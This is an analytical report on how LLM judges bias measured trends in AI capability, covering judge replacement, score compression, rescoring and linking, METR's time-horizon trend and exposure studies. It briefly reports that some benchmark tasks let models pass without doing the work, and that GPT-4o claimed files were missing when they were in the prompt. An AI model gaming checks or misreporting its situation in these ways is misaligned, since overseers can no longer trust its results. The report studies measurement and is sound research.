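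Another possibility is that strong agents' failed patches are more often almost right. Li expected judges to be more lenient towards failures on tasks that many other agents had solved, where near misses might be common. They were more lenient on web tasks, but on coding tasks they accepted failed patches 38 to 48 percentage points less often when all the other agents had solved the issue than when none had. This doesn't rule out near misses, because the number of other agents that solved an issue is a poor measure of how close a particular patch came. Nobody has yet established why judges accept strong coding agents' failures more often.

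Longer tasks may push the bias in the opposite direction. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports an earlier analysis in which three judges of web agents recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis and caution that length may not be the cause. If newer agents succeed at longer tasks, a judge with this weakness would miss more of their successes and flatten the trend. This could happen even when the judge has no information about which agent it is judging.

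### The likely sign of the bias

Errors that depend on the agent may be small when the judge is accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 combinations of judging method and model on agents that operate phone apps, and found that more accurate judges gave better estimates of the agents' success rates. The best judge agreed with human verdicts 90.9% of the time, and its estimates of 24 agents' success rates had a correlation of 0.97 with the rates based on human verdicts. With a correlation this high, the judge can't have changed the order of the agents much, but it could still have compressed the differences between their success rates.

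With a less accurate judge, the direction of the bias depends on the task. The estimated trend is probably too flat when questions have definite answers, the judge has no answer key, and the newest models can answer more of them correctly than the judge can. The trend may well be too steep when the work is open-ended, failures are common, and stronger agents' failures look more convincing. This second expectation is less certain because it rests mainly on one set of coding issues.

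The bias can also change direction within a single trend, for example if a judge always accepts 90% of correct work but its false-acceptance rate rises steadily as the agents improve.

| True success rate | False-acceptance rate | Judged success rate | Judged gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 41% | |
| 50% | 45% | 67.5% | 26.5 points |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 16.5 points |

The true gain is 20 points each time. The judge overstates the first gain because half of the second agent's work fails, which gives the judge many failures to wrongly pass. The third agent has fewer failures. The average judged gain is 21.5 points, so the overall slope is nearly right, but an analyst would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

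## What happens when the judge is replaced partway through a trend?

When evaluators replace the judge partway through a trend, the scores before and after the switch differ because both the models and the judge changed. If only the newest judge grades each new model, a change in the judge's severity looks the same as a change in capability.

### Why judges change

Evaluators often switch judges because a better model has come out. They can also lose a judge or have it replaced without choosing to, because most judges run on their developers' servers. Some model names are aliases for whichever dated version the developer currently offers, so the developer can change the judge without the evaluator noticing.

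Developers also retire models. OpenAI classes each model as active, deprecated or shut down, and its standard service no longer accepts requests for models that have been shut down. The announcements can be unclear. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed out that the shutdown list included the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the dated version behind it, so readers couldn't tell whether that version would be shut down too.

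Sunkavalli lost Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge partway through the essay study, when its provider restricted it as a legacy model before the English marking began.

### A step that looks like a slope

Suppose one model comes out each year for four years, and each deserves a 6. Judge A correctly gives the first two a 6, and Judge B, which is one point more lenient, gives the last two a 7.

| Year | Reference score | Judge | Judge score |
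|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | A | 6 |
| 2024 | 6 | A | 6 |
| 2025 | 6 | B | 7 |
| 2026 | 6 | B | 7 |

The fitted slope is 0.4 marks a year, although the models did not improve. Over the three years the line rises by 1.2 marks, which is more than the difference between the judges. The 95% interval for the slope is wide and includes zero because there are only four points. If there were three equally good models a year, the interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.54, and the false trend would be statistically significant.

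A harsher judge can hide real progress in the same way. If the models deserved 6.0, 6.4, 6.8 and 7.2 but Judge B scored one mark too low, the scores would be 6.0, 6.4, 5.8 and 6.2, and the fitted slope would be zero.

An analyst who knows when the switch happened can add a variable for the judge to the regression. The slope then depends only on differences between models that the same judge marked, which gives the correct answer in both examples. But this assumes that capability did not jump at the switch, because the estimated judge effect would include any such jump. The method also cannot work if every year has its own judge, because no judge then marks models from two different years.

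### How much a new version changes the marks

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same 977 Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000.

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
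| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They didn't all go in the same direction, even within one model family. Claude Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter. An evaluator therefore can't adjust for a new judge by assuming that newer judges are stricter.

Sunkavalli had expected new versions to change severity while leaving agreement with the human scores about the same. In fact, agreement also changed clearly in four of the five pairs, rising in two and falling in two. (These comparisons are of models as one hosting platform served them, so changes in the platform's software may have contributed.)

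If an evaluator had marked a group of essays with Sonnet 4.5 and later marked the same essays with Sonnet 4.6, the average would have fallen by 133 points, about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores. Sunkavalli tested a correction that uses 100 human-scored essays to estimate each version's average error and then subtracts it. Over many random choices of the 100 essays, the false decline shrank to an average of 0.1 points. A single correction could still be off, but 95% were within 13 points of the right answer.

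Detecting a shift takes fewer essays than correcting it. When both versions marked the same 20 essays, a simple statistical test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

A similar check can detect an unannounced update to the judge. The evaluator keeps a set of human-marked answers and regularly sends some of them to the current judge. The answers never change, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash during a stream of answers. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under evaluation. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after each new result, raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

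### Changes that an average does not show

A new judge may also spread its scores differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied three pairs of open-weight models. Both models in each pair scored the same machine-learning research proposals with the same instructions.

Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was slightly harsher than Gemma 3 on average across the main pool of proposals, by an amount that could have been chance. But it was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the proposals that human reviewers had rated weakest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated strongest. Gemma 4's scores therefore separated weak and strong proposals more widely, which means its λ was higher. If an evaluator switched from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 during a trend, improvements after the switch would raise scores more than earlier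 improvements of the same size.

In the third pair, the change was in the opposite direction. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote explanations specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem did not occur on a separate set of code reviews. If Mistral Small 3.2 had replaced the earlier version partway through a trend on research proposals, progress would have appeared to stop.

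A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. Of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions on these tasks, only two showed a reliable gain, both for the step from Qwen3's smallest size to the next. In one of the two, on an adversarial test, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. None of the MiniMax releases was reliably better than the one before.

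Yang and colleagues also measured how much padding an answer with irrelevant text made the judges favour it. This bias was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. If newer AI models write longer answers, replacing a judge that rewards length with one that mostly ignores it would lower their scores relative to those of earlier models.

### What economists found when they changed the rating model

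Economists have run into this problem while studying how AI affects jobs. Many ask a language model to rate each occupation's "exposure", meaning how much of its work AI could speed up, and then test whether pay or employment has changed more in occupations with higher exposure. The ratings are the explanatory variable in these studies, whereas in a capability trend they are the outcome.

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models score the same tasks with the same rubric. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, ranging from 14% to 51% according to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a Northwestern University article about the study. The choice of model also changed the estimated labour-market effects. Worker-level estimates varied 2.4-fold in size, and county-level estimates ranged from significantly negative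 to positive but insignificant.

Two models from the same company can disagree just as much. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists as 10% exposed, while GPT-5 rated them as just over 50% exposed. Because the rating model changed, the difference may not mean that economists' jobs became five times as exposed. Yin and colleagues warn that running an old rubric through a new model biases the updated exposure scores relative to the originals.

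In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate 1,100 combinations of task and occupation in Britain. The models ranked the combinations fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. But the share of British jobs with an exposure above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Switching to a different version of Google's Gemini changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model.

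The average rating of jobs' exposure to AI fell from 0.40 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge to 0.29 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across OpenAI's models, it rose and then fell. A researcher who re-rated the same jobs with each new Gemini would have found exposure declining during years when AI was improving quickly.

Henseke and colleagues avoided the differences in level between models by using each job's percentile rank. This works because one model rates all the jobs in each regression, so a tendency to rate every job high or low doesn't affect the ranks. Ranking can't correct a capability trend in which different judges scored different years, because ranks discard the change in level that the trend is meant to measure.

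Even with ranks, the choice of model mattered for some results. The estimated change in pay after 2022 varied little across the nine models, from −0.018 to −0.023 on a logarithmic scale. But for job adverts, once the analysis allowed for how easily people could do each job from home, seven models gave significant positive estimates and two gave small negative ones.

The difference comes from how much information was left to estimate each effect. Exposure and suitability for remote work were correlated at 0.82 across occupations, so the analysis of adverts relied on the few occupations where the two diverged. Small differences between the rating models' scores for those occupations could then change the sign of the result.

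Some ratings depend less on which model produces them. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric and found correlations of at least 0.965 between its main model's occupation scores and those of two other models. The average scores were also closer, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1, but switching to the model with the highest average would still have raised average exposure by about 4 points.

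### Keeping the old judge

The simplest way to avoid a step in the trend is to keep the same judge throughout. Its instructions and settings also have to stay the same, since Henseke and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt disturbed the ranking about as much as a change of OpenAI model. Freezing the judge takes almost no extra work at first, and it keeps old and new scores comparable.

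An evaluator can keep using the same version of a hosted judge only until its developer retires it. An open-weight judge avoids this problem, as long as the evaluator stores the exact version and can still run it.

The larger drawback of freezing the judge is that it falls behind the models it grades. As they overtake it, it may mark their correct answers wrong or accept more of their convincing failures, which can change the slope of the trend even though the judge stays the same. The evaluator also misses out on better judges. In Zhang and Yang's study, the average gap between the marks for sound and flawed proposals grew from 1.88 to 3.17 standard deviations when Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5, and from 1.00 to 3.92 when Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3. With Mistral, the gap shrank from 0.73 to 0.24, so the older judge was better.

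### Rescoring the old answers

The evaluator can have the new judge mark every answer in the trend, including those from the oldest models. This removes the step in scores caused by the change of judge, because one judge then supplies all the scores. The new judge's errors remain, and they can still depend on the quality of the answer or on which model wrote it.

Rescoring requires the original answers. If the evaluator saved only the scores and the developer has since retired the model, nobody can generate those answers again.

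Rescoring short texts costs little. The 110,571 judge requests in Sunkavalli's study cost about $460, or less than half a cent each. Long reports and records of an agent's work cost more to score, and the cost grows with every replacement. An evaluator who adds ten models a year and changes the judge every year would score 10 models' answers in the first year, 20 in the second and 50 in the fifth, for a total of 150 over five years, compared with 50 if the judge stayed the same. Each rescoring also changes published results.

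A newer judge may have seen old test material during training. When Zhang and Yang asked the two Qwen judges to identify the proposals, the newer one recognised 29% and the older one 12%. The two judges' scores differed more on the recognised proposals, but those proposals were also older and better on average, so recognition may not be the reason for the larger difference.

### Linking the judges

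A cheaper method is linking, in which both judges mark a shared set of answers and the evaluator uses the differences to convert the old scores to the new judge's scale. Linking requires no human marks, but without them the evaluator can tell only how the judges differ, not which one is right.

The simplest way to convert between the two judges' scores is to add or subtract their average difference, which is enough if the new judge is harsher or more lenient by the same amount at every level of quality. Suppose instead that the old judge has a λ of 0.7 and the new one is perfect. The models improve by one mark a year, and the evaluator compares the judges on the 2024 model's answers, which deserve a 6.

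| Model's year | Reference score | Judge | Judge score | Judged gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | Old | 4.6 | |
| 2023 | 5 | Old | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| 2024 | 6 | Both | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| 2025 | 7 | New | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 8 | New | 8.0 | 1.0 |

Both judges give the 2024 model a 6, so the evaluator finds no difference to correct. The trend then appears to speed up in 2025, when the evaluator switched to the better judge.

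A conversion with a multiplier as well as a constant could fix this example if the shared answers covered the full range of quality. Zhang and Yang tested such a conversion using 24 shared proposals. When they applied it to other proposals, the average marks of the two Qwen judges ended up further apart than before, as did those of the two Gemma judges. This was partly because Gemma 3's marks for the shared proposals spanned only two points, too narrow a range to estimate a multiplier.

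A larger and more typical set of shared proposals helped with the Qwen judges. With 40 or more proposals chosen at random, the conversion usually removed over three-quarters of the average difference between them. But for the Gemma judges, the conversion usually removed less than two-thirds of the average difference, even with 80 proposals.

The shared answers also have to resemble the ones in the trend. Zhang and Yang constructed half of their shared set to be clearly sound or clearly flawed. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations harsher than GPT-5.4 on that set but 0.73 harsher on the wider pool, so a correction based on the first figure would have been too small for the wider pool. For a capability trend, the safest approach would be to have both judges mark answers from the oldest and newest models while the old judge is still available.

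Errors can also build up over several replacements. If the correction for each replacement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, about what Sunkavalli found for corrections based on 100 human-marked essays, the combined error after four replacements has a standard deviation of about 13 points. Comparing every judge with the same human-marked answers avoids chaining the corrections, but it requires paying for human marking.

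Zhang and Yang suggest choosing between these remedies after a trial of about 200 judgments. If more than half of the new judge's scores are the same number, the evaluator should not use that judge. If its rankings of the answers differ from the old judge's by more than repeated marking would explain, the evaluator should rescore the old answers or keep the old judge. Linking is suitable only if the rankings agree and the overall level of the scores has shifted. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, and have since tried them on only two other pairs of judges.

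## Which published claims about AI progress are exposed to this bias?

Trends are most exposed to judge bias when a language model grades open-ended work. Some of the best-known figures on AI progress come instead from automatic tests or human ratings, which have their own errors. The risk also depends on the claim, because scores that rank models correctly can still give the wrong date for reaching a target.

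### Exams that AI models write and mark

In *Self-building benchmarks* (2025), del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each write a set of practical exams for office tasks such as preparing a budget or a tax return. For every exam, the model also wrote an answer key and a short program that marks submissions from 0 to 100. Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5 points and those released in 2025 averaged 66.5, a gain of 26 points in a year.

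A program, not a language model, marks the submissions, so identical answers always get identical marks. A language model makes the judgment about quality earlier, when it writes the answer key. The main check on a key was that the program had to give it at least 99%. This catches a mismatch between the key and the program, but not a wrong answer in the key. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler acknowledge that validation against human performance is still missing.

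A faulty key would probably make the trend too flat, because stronger models lose more marks to it. But much of the 26-point gain seems to come from newer models using the requested format more often. The program gave no marks to submissions in any other format. The share of invalid submissions was 49% for GPT-4o, 43% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 2% to 13% for the 2025 models.

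On average, about 34% of submissions from the 2024 models and 5% from the 2025 models were invalid. Dividing each group's average score by its share of valid submissions gives about 62 points for 2024 and 70 for 2025, which shrinks the gain from 26 points to about 8. This estimate is rough because the 2024 models may have returned valid submissions mainly on the easier exams.

Whether the larger figure is wrong depends on the claim it is used to support. GPT-4o often explained how to do the exam without doing it, or said that files were missing when they were in the prompt. An employer would count that as failure. But these failures are weak evidence of how well the model handles budgets, and the improvement can't continue at the same rate, because the 2025 models' average would have risen by only about 4 more points if they had submitted no invalid papers.

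Which model wrote the exam affected the scores much more than the ranking. On the 13 tasks for which all three models produced valid exams, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 54 points on its own exams, 26 on o3's and 72 on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini came last of the three on every set, including its own. If an evaluator had the newest model write a fresh exam each year, the measured trend would include differences in exam difficulty of this size.

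### Workers' ratings on a nine-point scale

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used human raters in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collecting more than 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each rater chose a task from their own occupation and rated five models' answers to it from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's answer, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's.

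In their main analysis, Mertens and colleagues count a rating of 7 or more as a success. By this standard, leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They also repeated the analysis with stricter thresholds.

| Lowest rating that counts as success | Success rate, all models | Time for the failure rate to halve | Time for feasible task length to double | Projected success rate in 2030 |
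|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 2.2–2.8 years | 2.7 months | 88–97% |
| 8 | 49.7% | 2.3–3.1 years | 2.4 months | 85–96% |
| 9 | 27.0% | 3.2–4.5 years | 1.6 months | 78–91% |

With a stricter threshold, progress looks slower if we measure how quickly failures disappear and faster if we measure how quickly models move on to longer tasks. Both columns come from the same ratings. The statistical model behind them is

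log-odds of success = α + δR + β log₁₀T

where R is the release date in years and T is how long the task takes a person. For leading models and a threshold of 7, δ is 0.411 and β is −0.308. To keep the success rate constant while T doubles, R has to rise by 0.301 × 0.308 / 0.411, which is about 0.23 years, or 2.7 months.

The doubling time is therefore short if δ is large or β is close to zero. When β is close to zero, success barely depends on task length, so even a tiny improvement makes much longer tasks feasible at the same success rate. This is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates. The failure rate falls slowly when success is rare, which explains the longer halving times at a threshold of 9.

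The study's design avoids several problems with AI judges. The same pool of workers rated old and new models during the same period, so the graders did not change as new models were released. Workers needed at least six months' experience in the occupation, and Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of quality problems. However, the scale is still capped, and 27% of answers already get the maximum score of 9.

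Mertens and colleagues say that noise in the ratings is unlikely to bias their estimates materially. That would be true of classical error, but mistakes in a pass-or-fail outcome shrink the differences between models. Their appendix contains a sign of this. They excluded workers who failed more than one of the survey's four attention checks. Across all 41 models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.414 a year among workers who passed every check and by 0.336, about 19% less, among those who failed one.

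For a three-hour task, these estimates imply that the more attentive workers accepted about 45% of answers from models released in mid-2023 and 65% from models released in mid-2025. The less attentive workers accepted about 48% and 65%, so they were more generous to the weaker models, as we would expect from raters who compress the scale. The difference between the slopes is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups also rated different tasks, which could also explain it.

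### Trends that rely on automatic tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known trend in AI capability. It tracks the time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks.

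LLM judges have little opportunity to bias the trend in METR's graph. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which is otherwise highly critical of the benchmark, quotes METR's original paper as stating that all its tasks are "automatically scorable". But automatic scoring can be wrong. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring program had errors or a model could easily pass without doing the work.

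The revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, and it did not separately estimate the effect of the scoring repairs. The new doubling time was within the old confidence interval, but the example shows that a trend can change noticeably even when no judge is involved.

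The human times are another source of error, because the trend is measured in them. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the revised suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

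The slope identity explains the difference. Analysts fit the trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises the whole line without changing its slope. The error does affect forecasts of when models will reach a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the forecast date would be wrong by a little over four months.

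ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that would change the slope of the trend line. If more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy ones. Newer models' horizons depend more on the hard tasks, so the error would be larger for newer models and make progress look too slow.

### What automatic tests leave out

A trend based on automatic tests covers only work that a program can check, and AI may be improving faster at that work than at other things. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to use when a program can recognise success. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around the time that reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are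 harder to verify.

METR's November report added some open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. This result comes from human graders and is informative about models' current ability, but a score of zero can't yet show how fast models are improving.

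Records of AI use at work cover a wider range of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that coding agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The trend also depends on which tasks staff give the agents, no matter who grades the work. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. If those were the only two kinds of task and the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% even if the agents improved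 at neither. If staff instead gave better agents harder work, the trend would understate the agents' improvement.

Agents can also perform much worse on workplace tasks than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adjusts for unclear tasks and faulty tools and estimates that agents complete OpenAI's internal tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about 16 minutes long. He calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark, at the same success rate, are 33 times as long.

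Part of that gap comes from the way each source measures time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. Naam also notes that OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports, so an analyst who combined figures from both could create a false step in the trend.

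An index that combines many benchmarks includes the errors of each one, roughly in proportion to that benchmark's weight. Benchmarks marked against an answer key, like *Humanity's Last Exam*, are less at risk than those marked against a rubric, like *BenGER*. For example, if all the benchmarks have the same true slope, but the judge makes the slope 50% too steep for the fifth of them that are marked against a rubric, the slope of a simple average would be 10% too steep.

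### Which errors damage which claims

People use the same trend line to claim that one model is better than another, that scores rise by a certain amount each year, that progress has sped up, or that models will reach a target by a certain date. The table shows how some common errors affect each claim when the true scores rise steadily or, for claims about a change of pace, at two different rates.

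| Judge error | Order of models | Average slope | Change of pace | Date of reaching a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally severe on every answer | Correct | Correct | Correct | Too late |
| Equal compression at every level (λ below 1) | Correct | Too shallow | Ratio of the two rates is correct | Too late for high targets, too early for low ones |
| Extra marks that increase steadily with release date (γ above 0) | Newer models may rank too high | Too steep | Ratio is too close to 1 | Too early |
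| Compression only near the top | Correct, but gaps shrink | Too shallow | False slowdown | Too late for high targets |
| More lenient judge takes over partway | May be wrong across the switch | Too steep | False jump | Too early after the switch |

Claims about how models rank are the safest, because they require only that the judge's scores rise with quality and don't depend on which model wrote the answer. Even rankings can fail, as they did with one of Li's judges of customer-service agents.

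A claim about acceleration compares two slopes, so it can be correct even if both slopes are wrong. If yearly gains are 10 and then 19 points, a judge with a λ of 0.7 reports 7 and 13.3, and the second gain is still 1.9 times the first. But if the judge also scores newer models too high, by an extra 3 points each year, the reported gains are 10 and 16.3, and the ratio falls to 1.6.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes a claim of this kind. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own index of benchmark results has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so judge error is probably not the main concern. METR warns that such an index may overstate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023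 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. Outsiders can't fully check the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Uneven units can also make progress appear to speed up or slow down when it hasn't. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks, without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

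In METR's revised estimates, the early versions of GPT-4 had time horizons of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Models crossed the easy stretch of the horizon scale between those releases, so some of the rapid growth in that period may reflect the units rather than gains in capability. This error affects any comparison of the pace of progress before and after models crossed that stretch, but it doesn't affect the order of the models, since a longer horizon still means a better model.

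Recent points on a trend are often the least certain, which makes a change of pace hard to establish. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and suggests that an apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over 5 hours, so the interval is consistent with anything from almost no improvement to more than three doublings.

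### A forecast from compressed scores

Forecasts need both the current score and its rate of increase to be right. Suppose the best current model has a reference score of 60 out of 100, the score is rising by 10 points a year, and a company will let models work unsupervised once they score 90. At that rate, models will reach 90 in three years.

The company sees only the scores from a judge that follows S = 15 + 0.7Y. The current model scores 57, and scores rise by 7 points a year. A straight line through these scores reaches 90 after (90 − 57) / 7 ≈ 4.7 years.

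The judged score will not reach 90 on that date or any later one, because the judge gives even a perfect answer only 15 + 0.7 × 100 = 85. After three years, when models are good enough to work unsupervised, their judged score will be 78. A year later it will reach 85 and stop rising, and the company may conclude that AI has stalled just short of its target. The company could not have predicted this plateau from the earlier scores, because they all lie exactly on a straight line.

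The forecast is wrong because the target is on the reference scale while the scores are on the judge's scale. If the company had the judge mark human work that deserves a 90, the judge would give it 78. The forecast would then be (78 − 57) / 7 = 3 years, which is correct even though the slope is still 30% too shallow. A claim that models will match human experts can therefore be correct despite compression, provided that the same judge marks the experts' work and scores human and AI answers of equal quality alike.

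Matching the scales in this way doesn't correct a forecast for drift. If the judge also adds 3 points for each later year of release, the judged scores rise by 10 points a year and reach 78 after 2.1 years, when the reference score is only 81. The company would then let models work unsupervised almost a year too soon.

### How large is the bias in published trends?

Measuring the bias requires fitting the same trend twice, once to judge scores and once to reference scores for the same answers. Li's comparison of judges with automatic tests on coding agents comes close, but it covers only single upgrades on one set of coding issues, so the result may not apply to trends over several years or to other kinds of work.

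The size of the grading bias in the public trends described here is unmeasured, because none of them provides the comparison needed to measure it. The AI-written exams have no human marks, and only one worker rated each answer in the study by Mertens and colleagues. METR repaired its scoring programs at the same time as it changed its tasks, so comparing its two doubling times doesn't isolate the effect of scoring errors.

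## How can the bias be detected?

The most direct way to detect the bias is to get reference scores for a random sample of answers from every period, subtract them from the judge's scores, and regress the differences on release date. The slope is the bias in the trend, whatever caused it. Other tests help find the cause. Several common checks, such as the judge's correlation with human marks, can look reassuring even when the trend is badly wrong.

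### Regressing the judge's error on the date

The test follows from the slope identity. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric guide to using language-model labels in research, gives the same result for any explanatory variable and recommends estimating the bias on a random subset of the data.

The sample has to be random because a judge's accuracy depends on which answers it marks. In Crayton's experiment on prompts, 96% of the automatic scorer's positive labels for one prompt were right in a balanced sample, but only 67% in a sample chosen to include many difficult cases. An analyst who labels only the answers that look doubtful may find an error slope that does not apply to the rest. The analyst can label more answers from some periods than others if they choose randomly within each period and weight the labels in the regression to restore each period's share. Ameur and colleagues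 likewise recommend auditing a random sample of current outputs with known selection probabilities.

Experts should mark the sample without seeing which model wrote an answer or when. If they expect newer models to be better, their marks will drift too, and the resulting difference between their marks and the judge's will look like judge error.

A judge can be inaccurate even when the slope is near zero, because compression and drift can cancel at one rate of progress and stop cancelling when the rate changes. A straight line can also miss errors that rise and then fall, so it is worth plotting the average error for each period as well.

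### How many labels the test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a bias of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of independent labels is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (b² × Var(t))

where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's errors around the fitted line, b is the bias to detect in marks a year, and Var(t) is the variance of the release dates in the sample. Dates spread evenly over three years have a variance of 0.75. The table shows the results for σ = 1.5 marks.

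| Bias to detect (marks a year) | Labels spread evenly over three years | Half the labels at the start, half at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 260 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 590 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 2,350 | 780 |

Detecting a bias one-third as large takes nine times as many labels. Labelling only the oldest and newest answers cuts the number needed by two-thirds, but provides no information about the years in between.

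Detecting bias in pass-or-fail judges also takes large samples. If half the answers are correct and the judge accepts 60% of the incorrect ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones, the standard deviation of its errors is about 0.54. Detecting a bias of 5 percentage points a year over three years then takes about 1,200 labels.

These numbers assume that each label provides independent information about the error slope. Answers from one model usually don't, because a judge that overrates one of them, perhaps for its style, will tend to overrate the others. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Recent Developments in Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a rule of thumb for how much such clusters increase the variance of a slope:

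1 + ρₓ × ρᵤ × (m − 1)

In this formula, m is the number of answers per cluster, ρᵤ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster, and ρₓ is the corresponding correlation for the explanatory variable. All of a model's answers have the same release date, so ρₓ is 1 and the full increase applies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the equivalent calculation for an average score. With an error correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large with 10 answers per cluster and 3.4 times as large with 25.

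In an example, Cameron and Miller estimate the effect of workplace injury rates on wages, using data on 1,498 workers in nine occupations. Everyone in an occupation has the same injury rate, just as every answer from a model has the same date. Allowing for the clusters raised the standard error from 0.0044 to 0.0164.

Adding more labels cannot make up for having too few models. With ten models and a correlation of 0.1 between errors within the same model, even an unlimited number of labels provides no more information than 100 independent labels, which is too few to detect a bias of 0.3 marks a year with 80% power. Seventeen labels from each of 40 models, or 680 in total, would be enough.

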